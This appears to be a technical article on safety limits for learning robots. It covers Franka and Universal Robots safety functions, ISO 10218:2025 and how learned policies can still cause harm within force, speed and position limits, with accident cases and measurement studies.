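The only necessary condition the specification lists for torque commands is that they change by no more than 1 Nm per millisecond. This limit prevents jolts but not strong pushes. A program that raises the torque by 1 Nm every millisecond reaches a strong joint's full 87 Nm in 87 milliseconds, which is less than the 100 milliseconds between decisions at a rate of ten per second.

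Franka Robotics' client library, which runs on the researcher's computer, includes optional functions that bring commands within the robot's limits before the library sends them. The company's *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h* (2023) sets most of the functions' limits slightly inside the robot's own, for example at 9.999 rad/s² instead of 10.

This rate limiter prevents aborts, but it isn't an independent safeguard because it runs in the same program as the commands it corrects, so a crash stops both. It makes no allowance for lost network messages. Its copy of the position-dependent speed limits is also out of date, and according to the file, programmers should read the limits from the robot instead on system versions from 5.9. With the base joint at 2.1 radians and turning towards its end stop, the old copy permits 2.49 rad/s, while the current specification permits 2.44. A command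 between the two would pass the limiter and still exceed the robot's limit.

### Which certified functions stay active

TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 117181 0001 Rev. 03* (2026) records that the Franka Research 3 passed testing to EN ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, at Performance Level d, Category 3. The certificate covers functions that a research program can't use. Franka Robotics' manual, written for system version 5.8, states that the Franka Control Interface can't control the arm while any of these three functions is active:

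- **Cartesian position monitoring**, which checks whether the flange, elbow, wrist and tool stay inside or outside a defined box.
- **Cartesian speed monitoring**, which checks the speed of the same points.
- **Joint position monitoring**, which protects the joint limits and prevents the arm from hitting itself or trapping something between its links.

The manual places no such restriction on the emergency stop, the enabling devices, the two configurable safety inputs or standstill monitoring. An enabling device is a three-position switch that permits motion only while someone holds it in the middle position. A laboratory can still wire a gate switch to a safety input so that opening the gate stops the arm, but the certified system doesn't check how fast or where the policy moves the arm. None of the monitoring functions in the manual limits force, with or without a research program.

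Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* states that the safety functions apply "with limitations for FCI Usage". It also says that the declaration of incorporation, the document with which a manufacturer vouches for an industrial robot under European machinery law, doesn't apply to this arm because research use falls outside that law. Software limits on speed and position are therefore the only limits, apart from the mechanical stops, that constrain a learning policy on this arm.

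### Universal Robots: limits with wide tolerances

Universal Robots' certified functions cover more quantities, and the company's table lists no exception for commands from an external program. Joint position limits slow or stop the arm before a joint passes its limit. The table below gives the published tolerances of the other main functions, with an example of what each tolerance amounts to.

| Function | Tolerance | Example |
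|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | 1.15°/s | 1.6 cm/s at a point 80 cm from the joint |
| Tool position and orientation | 40 mm and 3° | Eight times the 5 mm clip in *SERL*'s example script |
| Speed of tool and elbow | 50 mm/s | A tenth of a speed of 0.5 m/s |
| Force at the tool | 25 N | The pull of a 2,000 N/m spring stretched by 12.5 mm |
| Momentum | 3 kg·m/s | 0.15 m/s for a moving mass of 20 kg |
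| Power | 10 W | 20 N at 0.5 m/s |
| Stopping time | 50 ms | 2.5 cm at 0.5 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 40 mm | – |

The force limit sets a calculated torque range for each joint that keeps the force at the tool or elbow within the permitted level. The joints stay within that range, and the arm stops if this isn't enough. The power limit reduces torque but maintains speed. The momentum limit is meant for impacts. At a layer below these limits, each joint has a factory torque limit that users can't change, and exceeding it cuts the power immediately.

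An engineer should leave room for the tolerance on both sides of the setting. The cautious setting for keeping the force below 100 N is 75 N. The policy's own force limit should then be no higher than 50 N to avoid unwanted stops.

The tolerances on Universal Robots' safety functions are too wide to protect small parts, so a robot can satisfy every function and still bend each connector pin it touches. The company describes the stop that external protective devices trigger as a way to protect people rather than the robot, equipment or products. When Stranghöner and colleagues limited contact force to 5 N on a UR3e, one of the company's arms, they used their own fast controller.

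### What Performance Level d, Category 3 means

A performance level describes how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not act when needed. The levels run from a, the lowest, to e. Level d covers rates between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Universal Robots gives a rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function, which is less than one dangerous failure in 5.6 million hours. At the upper limit of that rate, a given function would fail dangerously about once in more than 600 years of continuous operation on one robot, or about once every eight months across a fleet of a thousand.

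The category describes the structure of the system that performs the function. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, each of which reads the sensors and can stop the robot. If one channel fails, the other can still stop the robot, and the system detects the failure where reasonably possible. Several undetected faults together can still disable the function.

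Neither rating measures whether an engineer chose the right limit. A speed limit of 2 m/s at Level d is enforced very reliably, but the speed is still dangerous. The rating also doesn't cover unrated parts of a safeguard. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of a stop that depends on a robot function at Level b and a gripper function at Level c. If the individual failure rates are unknown, the combination reaches only Level b. A stop that relies on an ordinary Python program to detect the danger has no rating, however good the robot's own stopping function is.

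DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers based on the previous standards, therefore doesn't let a company rely on force or speed limits that aren't safety functions when it measures whether contact with the robot could hurt someone. The company has to switch those limits off for the measurement or assume the worst case. The action scale, *SERL*'s clip and a learned policy's tendency to move gently would not count in such a test.

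### What a protective stop costs a learning run

A protective stop is one that a safety function or protective device triggers to prevent harm. Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** removes motor power immediately and applies the brakes.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to slow the arm down, then applies the brakes and removes the power.
- **Category 2** also slows the arm down with the motors, but leaves the power on and monitors the standstill.

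These stop categories have nothing to do with Category 3 in the performance rating.

Recovery causes most of the disruption to a learning run. On the Franka arm, clearing a speed violation takes only a click in the user interface. If a joint has passed its limit, someone has to hold down an enabling device and move the joint back with on-screen buttons. If power fails while the brakes are open, the arm may lose track of a joint's position, and only a safety operator can restore it. According to the manual, the arm may then miss poses it learned earlier, so a policy trained before the fault would also need checking.

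Suppose attempts last 10 seconds, one in 20 causes a stop, and a person needs two minutes to clear each stop. Twenty attempts then take 320 seconds instead of 200. Much more time is lost if no one is there, because the first stop ends the run. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 causes a stop, an unattended overnight run ends after less than three hours on average.

A stop can also distort the training data. If the program discards interrupted attempts, the policy never learns what caused them. If it records them as ordinary timeouts, many algorithms calculate the action's value as if rewards had continued, which makes the dangerous action look harmless. The program should record the stop as a failure, with the action that preceded it. Franka Robotics points out that the safety function that triggered the stop is inactive while a person is recovering the arm. The training program must therefore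 not resume sending commands until the recovery is complete.

### Why the wrapper's limits belong inside the firmware's

Wrapper limits should take effect before firmware limits, because the firmware often just stops the arm. The wrapper can instead shorten an action, let the attempt continue and report the change to the learning algorithm.

Oh and colleagues set their software joint limits 5 degrees inside the robot's firmware limits for three joints and 10 degrees inside for the other three. The margin a joint needs depends on its speed. With 15 checks a second and braking at 10 rad/s², a joint turning at 0.5 rad/s can travel 2.6 degrees past the software limit, so 5 degrees is enough. At 1 rad/s it can travel 6.7 degrees, which is enough to cross a 5-degree margin and reach the firmware limit. A filter that lowers the allowed speed as the joint approaches its software limit needs less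 margin than a check that reacts only after the joint has crossed it.

The margin also keeps the policy from using part of the joint's range. An engineer can make the margin smaller by moving the check into the fast controller. At 1,000 checks a second, the joint turning at 1 rad/s overshoots by 2.9 degrees, nearly all of it braking distance.

### When the simulator leaves out a limit

A policy trained in simulation adapts to the simulator's limits. If the real robot enforces different limits, the result depends on how the robot responds.

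An abort is the easiest case to notice. A simulated joint may complete the 0.034-radian displacement within a single decision, and the policy may learn to depend on this. The same motion breaks the acceleration limit and stops the arm when it is sent to the Franka arm as position commands. Aljalbout and colleagues' policies often broke such limits, and they ran on the physical arm only with a filter and rate limiter in place.

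A silent correction is harder to detect. The Franka arm adjusts commands that break only a recommended condition, and Universal Robots' arms slow down when they could not otherwise stop within a set time or distance. The policy commands 1 m/s and gets perhaps 0.6. If it learned to time a grasp or a catch at the higher speed, it will miss, and the error log won't record the cause. A policy that reacts to its own lag may also issue larger commands, which bring it closer to the other limits.

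The simulator should therefore include each limit and what the robot does when it reaches one. If the real robot aborts, the simulated attempt should end, and if it slows down, the simulated robot should slow down by the same amount. When a limit is hard to model, the alternative is to train with a stricter one that is easy to model, so that the policy rarely reaches the real limit.

### Soft hardware and current limits

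Mechanical compliance reduces the force of an impact without sensors or software. When the 3 kg arm from the earlier examples hits a hard surface at 0.25 m/s, padding with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m cuts the peak force from 97 N to 29 N. The padding must compress by almost 6 mm to do this, so a thinner layer would flatten completely and the peak force would be higher.

Springs inside the joints also keep most of the motor rotor's effective mass out of the initial impact. A gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox therefore acts like 1 kg·m², which adds about 1.6 kg to the effective mass at a point 80 cm from the joint. A spring between the gearbox and the link lets the link stop before the rotor does.

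The spring makes precise control harder, and it stores energy. A joint spring with a stiffness of 200 Nm/rad stores 1 J at a torque of 20 Nm, more than ten times the kinetic energy of the 3 kg arm at 0.25 m/s. If the gripper slips off a stuck part, that energy accelerates the arm even if the motors are off.

Current limits work in nearly every electric robot because a motor's torque is proportional to its current. A limit set in the motor drive still holds when the policy, the wrapper and the main computer have all failed. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot monitored current in a fast software loop, which protects against bad actions but not against a crash of the loop. A fuse needs no software, but it takes time to heat up and melt, so it can protect the wiring from fire but is too slow to protect a finger from being pinched. Like any torque cap, a current limit must leave enough torque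 to brake and to hold up the load.

### Why cutting the power can do harm

Switching off the motors after an unknown fault can be dangerous because it removes the force that holds the robot up. A 3 kg load at the end of a horizontal 80 cm arm falls almost freely if the motors lose power and the joint has no brake. After falling half a metre, it moves at 3.1 m/s and has 15 J of kinetic energy, over 150 times what it would have at 0.25 m/s. A walking robot also collapses without motor power, so a switch that only cuts the battery is a poor emergency stop unless a harness holds the robot.

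Industrial arms have brakes that lock when power is lost. A Category 1 stop is gentler than an immediate power cut (Category 0) because the motors slow the arm first, but it relies on working motor control. Universal Robots' choice of Category 0 for excess joint torque therefore makes sense, since a joint that exceeds its factory limit may no longer be under proper control.

On the Franka arm, the default setting cuts power to the gripper after an emergency stop or a Category 1 stop. A gripper that needs power to hold on will then drop its load, so the engineer has to choose one that stays closed without power or change the setting.

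Brakes can also trap someone, so the DGUV guidance requires a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. After a force stop, Universal Robots' arms normally back off to where they were before the force limit was exceeded. But the ordinary controller performs this motion, and the company states that the motion isn't part of the safety function, so it can't be relied on to free a trapped hand.

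### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and any fences. The new edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), specifies requirements for safe design, protective measures and instructions. Its clauses cover stopping functions, speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, mechanical and software limits on motion, and movement without drive power. It also adds requirements for cases where cybersecurity affects safety. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for people to work beside.

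The 2011 edition required Level d with Category 3, or an equivalent, for safety functions in general. The new one divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions, which Ferraro and colleagues list:

1. Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg.
2. Its tool can't move faster than 250 mm/s.
3. It can't exert more than 50 N in a standard test.

A Class I robot's safety functions need only reach Level b. All other robots are Class II and generally need Level d. Designers can now reach Level d without Category 3 if the rate of dangerous failures stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

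The classification depends on what the machine can do with no safety function limiting it, so software that keeps a fast arm slow doesn't make it Class I. A 40 cm arm reaches 250 mm/s when a single joint turns at 36 degrees a second, so many light, weak arms will still fall into Class II.

Part 2 gives a default level for each safety function of an installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists Level d for protective stops, enabling devices and reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s), and Level c for the emergency stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 2 also limits the force and pressure of contact with people.

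In the European Union, manufacturers who follow a listed standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218 to the list in September 2026. The list expires on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation replaces the directive it is based on.

### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 applies to manipulators for industrial use, so it doesn't cover many of the machines used in learning experiments. It excludes consumer products, service robots and any setting open to the public. A four-legged robot without an arm is therefore out of scope, as is a hobby arm sold for home use. The standard also doesn't address the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform. A humanoid in a factory has arms that resemble industrial ones, but the standard wasn't written to cover the risk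 of it falling over.

Such robots do have protective features, including the Unitree Go1's joint protection and the restricted joint ranges of the robot in *The Open Ant*. These features can save a motor or gearbox, but they don't replace a Level d function unless someone has assessed them to the same standard. A laboratory shouldn't assume that a "protection mode" in a product description has been assessed to that standard.

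If the robot has no rated safety controller, the laboratory has to put protection around it. A fence with a rated gate switch can cut motor power through a rated relay, independently of the robot's software. A legged robot or an arm without brakes will then fall, so the designer has to provide a harness for the legged robot or a support beneath the arm. Low mass, padding and current limits in the motor drives reduce the harm if the other layers fail. The wrapper and the fast controller still have to protect the robot and the objects it handles.

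## How can a robot still do harm when every limit is respected?

Force, speed and position limits have to allow whatever a task needs, so a policy can use the maximum they permit at the wrong moment. It can also build up a large force from many small actions, each within its bounds. Some harms, such as a burn from a soldering iron or a load slipping from a gentle grip, have little to do with force, speed or position. Few papers document learned policies causing such harm on physical robots. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations, calculations and news reports of accidents.

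### Why rewards push policies towards the limits

A reward that depends only on finishing the task quickly does not penalize a policy for pressing harder. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), a simulated arm had to push an object to a target. Policies without force or touch readings learned to shove the object hard enough that it slid to the target, or to roll it. A policy with a force sensor, whose reward included a force term with a threshold of 50 N, avoided excessive force and succeeded more often. However, the simulated table was almost frictionless, which makes shoving unusually effective.

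An engineer can't always prevent this harm by lowering the limit, because some tasks briefly need a large force. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of hammering a nail. A torque limit high enough for the strike also allows that force during the rest of the motion. The paper's alternative is to penalize hard impacts and add a curiosity reward that encourages the robot to keep exploring contact.

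A looser limit can also change what the robot does in normal operation. In He and Deng's simulations, policies advanced faster when the permitted force was higher, and the reward encouraged this.

### Force from a setpoint beyond the surface

To press on something, a policy that commands positions has to place the setpoint past the surface. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Force-from-Motion in Robot Learning*, analyse the consequences with a theoretical example of a robot that pushes a cube along a straight line. Without damping, the controller's force is the stiffness $K$ times the distance from the robot's position $q$ to the setpoint $q_d$. If friction holds the cube until the force reaches $F_{\min}$, the robot can move it only if

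$$K \ge \frac{F_{\min}}{q_d - q}.$$

Suppose the robot has 1 m of travel, the cube takes 20 N to move, and the setpoint has to stay within the robot's range. As the robot approaches the end of its range, the maximum distance between it and a setpoint ahead of it shrinks.

| Robot's distance from the end | Stiffness needed to move the cube | Force if the policy commands the far end from the near end |
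|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 N/m | 20 N |
| 50 cm | 40 N/m | 40 N |
| 10 cm | 200 N/m | 200 N |
| 2 cm | 1,000 N/m | 1,000 N |

To push the cube to within 2 cm of the end, the designer needs a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. With that stiffness, a single random command at the near end results in a commanded force of 1,000 N, even though every setpoint is within the permitted range. Aljalbout and colleagues add that high stiffness can make the controller unstable when the policy is jittery, and that it rules out tasks where the robot has to be soft, such as working near a person.

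The designer could instead let the setpoint go up to 50 cm beyond the end of the range. A stiffness of 40 N/m is then enough everywhere, and the largest force drops to 60 N. But suppose the cube slips aside when the robot is 10 cm from the end. The spring still pulls with 24 N at that point and 20 N at the end stop. Without damping, a 3 kg robot hits the stop at 1.2 m/s. With a setpoint inside the range, the controller could have brought the robot to rest at that setpoint.

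The problem is mild for light objects and slippery surfaces, where a small offset is enough. For other tasks, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend action spaces that control the interaction explicitly, for example through force or stiffness. The main drawback is that human demonstrations are hard to collect for these action spaces.

### Small increments can build up a large force

If the software adds each increment to the previous setpoint, the force on a blocked gripper grows with every decision, as does the torque on a blocked joint. Suppose the gripper is touching a wall, the stiffness is 500 N/m, and the policy commands a 1 cm move towards the wall ten times a second. After two seconds the setpoint is 20 cm behind the surface and the gripper presses with 100 N. If the software instead adds each increment to the measured position, the force stays at 5 N.

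The offset has further effects if the wall gives way, as a stuck drawer or a jammed connector might. The table assumes an effective mass of 3 kg and critical damping, which is the least damping that prevents overshoot.

| After two seconds of pushing | Increments added to the measured position | Increments added to the previous setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the wall | 5 N | 100 N |
| Energy in the virtual spring | 0.025 J | 10 J |
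| Peak speed if the wall gives way | 5 cm/s | 95 cm/s |
| Time for the policy to remove the force by reversing its actions | 0.1 s | 2 s |

With the larger offset, the gripper reaches its peak speed after about 0.08 seconds and has moved 7 cm after 0.1 seconds, even though no single action exceeded 1 cm. The policy may not have time to respond. A workspace box wouldn't necessarily help, because a wall in the middle of the box leaves plenty of permitted space behind it.

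Designers still use the second method because it overcomes friction. Increments added to the measured position never produce more than 5 N, so they can't move the gripper against 6 N of friction. *IndustReal* (2023), which transfers assembly policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm, adds increments to the previous setpoint for this reason. The arm reached its targets to within about 2 mm, compared with 4.45 mm for Franka's own controller.

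The same paper warns that the offset can grow without bound in contact, as the accumulated error does in a controller with integral action. Its remedy, Leaky PLAI, clamps the distance between the setpoint and the measured position after every decision. With a 2 cm clamp, the example gripper could push with up to 10 N, enough to overcome the 6 N of friction, and the policy could remove that force in two decisions. *SERL*'s clip works similarly but acts in the fast control loop.

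Another remedy is to reset the setpoint to the measured position when the force passes a threshold, which immediately removes the spring force. The software should also reset the setpoint after every protective stop and at the start of each attempt, or the arm will lunge when the motors come back on. But if the offset is also holding up a load, the gripper sags after each reset unless the controller compensates for the weight separately. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, a 20 N load needs an offset of 4 cm, so the gripper sags by 4 cm.

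He and Deng keep their learned corrections from accumulating by defining each one as an offset of at most 0.5 mm from a planned path.

### Cases observed on physical robots

*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements, from 855 trials on a physical Franka arm. The policies learned in simulation to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut. The controller clipped the setpoint, which bounded the force it could command. The full method also gave the policy force readings and penalised it for exceeding a force threshold. Each figure in the table comes from 45 trials.

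| Policy | Average force, peg | Success, peg | Average force, gears | Success, gears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.5 N | 84% | 8.0 N | 98% |
| No force penalty, low stiffness | 6.9 N | 64% | 6.5 N | 82% |
| No force penalty, medium stiffness | 10.7 N | 71% | 9.5 N | 73% |
| No force readings, penalty or variation in the simulated physics | 11.8 N | 64% | 11.7 N | 69% |

The medium stiffness was 50% higher than the low one. Without the force penalty, the average force rose by 54% for the peg and 45% for the gears, as expected if the policy aimed equally far past the surface at both stiffnesses. On the nut task, the policy without the penalty pressed so hard that the nut always slipped out of the gripper. The controller's force bound was in place throughout but was too loose to prevent this.

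*SILO* (2026) reports another failure on a physical Franka arm, which had to route a cable through a clip. A policy trained without a penalty for touching the table or the clip failed in all 20 trials. A policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 10. A third version needed no penalty because it ran every action in a simulator first and sent the resulting joint angles to the real arm. If the simulated table stops the simulated arm, the real setpoint stops there too. This version succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, partly because it also reduced differences between the simulated and real controllers. It requires the position and shape of every obstacle, and the arm has to pause between steps.

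Other physical cases are less detailed. In *SpikeATac* (2025), a robot hand running a policy learned from demonstrations quickly crushed a paper object. After further training on the robot with touch readings and human feedback, the policy could handle the object for a long time without damaging it. Lupu and colleagues' robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiment, one policy failed a trial by pressing too hard at a turn.

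These cases are too few to show how often such harm occurs. Researchers more often count the times a limit was triggered. *CSO* (2026), for example, records 127 recoveries from workspace boundaries and safety stops in 21.5 hours of robot time, or about one every ten minutes.

### Trying again with more force

A robot may also be programmed to apply more force after a failed attempt. Noseworthy and colleagues tested this on a buckle that needs 15 N to snap shut. The policy started with a force threshold of 7.5 N, and the software raised it by 5 N whenever the policy didn't signal success. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt.

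Pressing harder works for a sturdy buckle, but *FORGE-plus* (2026) points out that it destroys fragile parts. The paper proposes a maximum force for each kind of object, which the robot must not exceed however often it fails. The protection then depends on identifying the object correctly.

### Harms that the usual limits don't measure

| Hazard | Why the usual limits miss it | Measure that addresses it |
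|---|---|---|
| Sharp tool | A small force on a tiny area can pierce skin. | A guard over the tool, and a lower force limit while it is exposed |
| Hot tool | Touching it burns at any force. | A temperature sensor, and a switch that turns off the heat outside the work area |
| Clamping | A steady push within the force limit can trap a hand. | Gaps too wide to trap a hand, padding, and a way to release the arm by hand |
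| Gripper force | The arm's limits don't control how hard the fingers squeeze. | A separate force limit for each object, and touch sensors |
| Dropped load | Opening the gripper takes no force or speed. | A check that something supports the load before the gripper opens |
| Overheating | A torque can be safe for a second and too high for a minute. | A limit on average heating, and a temperature sensor |
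| Falling | Gravity supplies the energy. | A harness, a clear area around the robot, or a controlled kneel |
| Motion that is wrong for the situation | The movement itself is normal. | Detection of people, and rules that depend on the object and the task |

### Sharp tools and clamping

The harm from a push depends on the contact area as well as the force. A 20 N push produces a pressure of 5 N/cm² through a 4 cm² pad, 500 N/cm² through a 4 mm² screwdriver tip, and 20,000 N/cm² through a 0.1 mm² point. This is why the standard for industrial installations limits both the force and the pressure on people.

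Limits built into the arm can't account for everything a tool does. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that "the end effector is not protected by the UR safety system", and that the system doesn't monitor whether the end effector or its cable is working. The arm's limits on position, speed and force still cover user-defined points on the tool. They can keep a knife inside a region or slow it down, but they can't ensure that its guard is closed.

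The company says its force limit is for clamping situations, and the limit does reduce the pressure on a trapped hand. But a force below the limit can still hold the hand there. Some motors also make it hard to push the machine away. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trained policies for a robot hand whose motors aren't back-drivable, meaning an outside force can't easily turn them. The researchers therefore ended any simulated attempt in which a fingertip pressed on the table with more than 10 N.

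In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that emergency stops are less adequate in homes and cafés than in closed laboratories, because people remain close to the robot and may need help after an accident. Stopping the robot doesn't free a person it has trapped. The hardware measures they list include force-limiting joints, soft materials and artificial skin that senses contact. These can reduce the clamping force on a person or detect clamping early.

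### Gripper force and dropped loads

A single limit on gripper force can be too high for one object and too low for another. *RUMI* (2026) shows this in simulation with a light bulb and an electrical transformer. When a device let operators feel contact, they squeezed the bulb with 5.7 N on average and the transformer with 22.8 N. Without this feedback, they used 18.5 N on the bulb and 15.8 N on the transformer. The policy trained on their demonstrations without feedback exceeded the bulb's breaking force in every trial. A gripper limit of 10 N would have protected the bulb but allowed less than half the force that operators with feedback used on the transformer.

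The grip force needed to hold a load also changes as the arm moves. To hold a 3 kg load between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with about 29 N. If the arm accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², the required force rises to 44 N. A gripper set to 35 N would hold the load at rest but drop it during this movement, even if the arm stayed within its speed and acceleration limits. Dropped from a height of 1 m, the load would land with 29 J of kinetic energy, about twenty times that of a 3 kg arm moving at 1 m/s.

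Touch and force readings can help a policy detect contact before it causes damage. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter* (2025) compared policies trained on demonstrations to pull objects out of a crowded space. A policy without force readings failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for one with force readings. A separate force limit is still necessary because even the better policy sometimes failed to react.

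### Overheating under steady torque

A motor can produce a large torque briefly but only a smaller one indefinitely. Suppose a joint's motor can hold at most 10 Nm indefinitely without overheating, and its torque limit is 30 Nm. If a policy makes the robot lean on a table with 20 Nm at that joint, the torque stays under the limit. But heating rises with the square of the torque, so the motor produces four times as much heat as it can shed.

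The controller can prevent overheating by keeping a running average of the squared torque. With an averaging time of one minute, a cold joint at a constant 20 Nm would reach the safe limit for that average after about 17 seconds. The robot should then put down its load or move to a posture that requires less torque.

Posture can also overload a joint. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes programs for physical robots. One of them, a two-armed robot, overloaded a wrist and stopped while lifting a bucket from a squat. An operator told the agent to make the robot stand up before lifting, and the agent kept this as a rule. The robot's own protection prevented worse damage, but it acted only after the overload.

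### Falls

If an 80 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, gravity releases about 630 J. No torque or speed limit on the joints can reduce that energy. In Muraccioli and colleagues' simulations, humanoids fell even when a filter kept them within all their limits.

A robot can also run too fast to stop safely. In August 2026 a humanoid in Beijing hit a barrier during a test run and fell on its back. Williams (2026), in *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, describes a robot that was going too fast to stop or turn. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports that it gave off a shower of sparks after the fall. The relevant limit is the highest speed from which the whole robot can brake without losing its balance, which may be lower than the speed its joints allow. The area around the robot also has to be clear to a radius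 of at least its height plus its stopping distance.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Kneeling lowers the centre of mass, so a fall releases less energy, and the robot doesn't have to balance on its feet. But it has to detect the person early enough to finish kneeling before they come within reach.

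Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found more work on physical safety than on standards. The review covers research on controlling falls and hardware faults, but Sárosi also found that the use of safety standards lags behind the technology.

### Motions that are wrong for the situation

In 2026 a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a young boy in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (The Asia Business Daily), reported that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously injured. Local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, and another G1 had injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, cites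 engineers who said the robot was working "as intended".

The kick shows how a normal movement can injure someone who comes too close, but it was part of a programmed performance, so it isn't evidence about learning by trial and error. Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 N, but the peak force of an impact also depends on the leg's speed and what it hits. A barrier at a safe distance would have addressed the hazard more directly than a limit on the robot's joints.

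A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI concerns a different problem, an alleged malfunction. In November 2025 the company's former head of product safety claimed he was fired for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to Futurism, the suit alleges that a robot suddenly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. Notebookcheck reports that Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance. If the account is accurate, the most relevant measures would be an independent torque limit and enough distance between robots and staff.

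Slow, gentle movements can be wrong too, such as pouring water onto a laptop or setting a plastic toy on a hot stove. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a simulator that scores this kind of damage. Every object, including the robot, starts with 100 health points. For mechanical damage, the number of points lost in each time step is

$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0)$$

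where $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and $F_{\perp}$ is the force across it, which stands in for squeezing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each. It takes no damage below the threshold $E$, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage grows above it. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, $E$ is 10 N and $\Lambda$ is 2, a load of 15 N removes 10 points per step and destroys the object in ten steps. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and contact with liquids.

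Balaji and colleagues used the score as part of the reward, and the resulting policies did less damage. The score is only an approximation, because someone has to choose the constants for each object. On a physical robot, the designer needs sensors that can detect the harm. *Physical AI* recommends basing rewards on quantities that can be checked independently, such as peak force, changes in mass and leaks.

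Some mistakes are gentle but irreversible, such as nudging an object out of reach. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) handles these by training a recovery policy on demonstrations before the robot starts exploring. On a physical Franka arm, the method substantially reduced how often a person had to intervene during training. But its designers have to anticipate the failures, because the recovery policy and the component that predicts failures both learn from data collected in advance.
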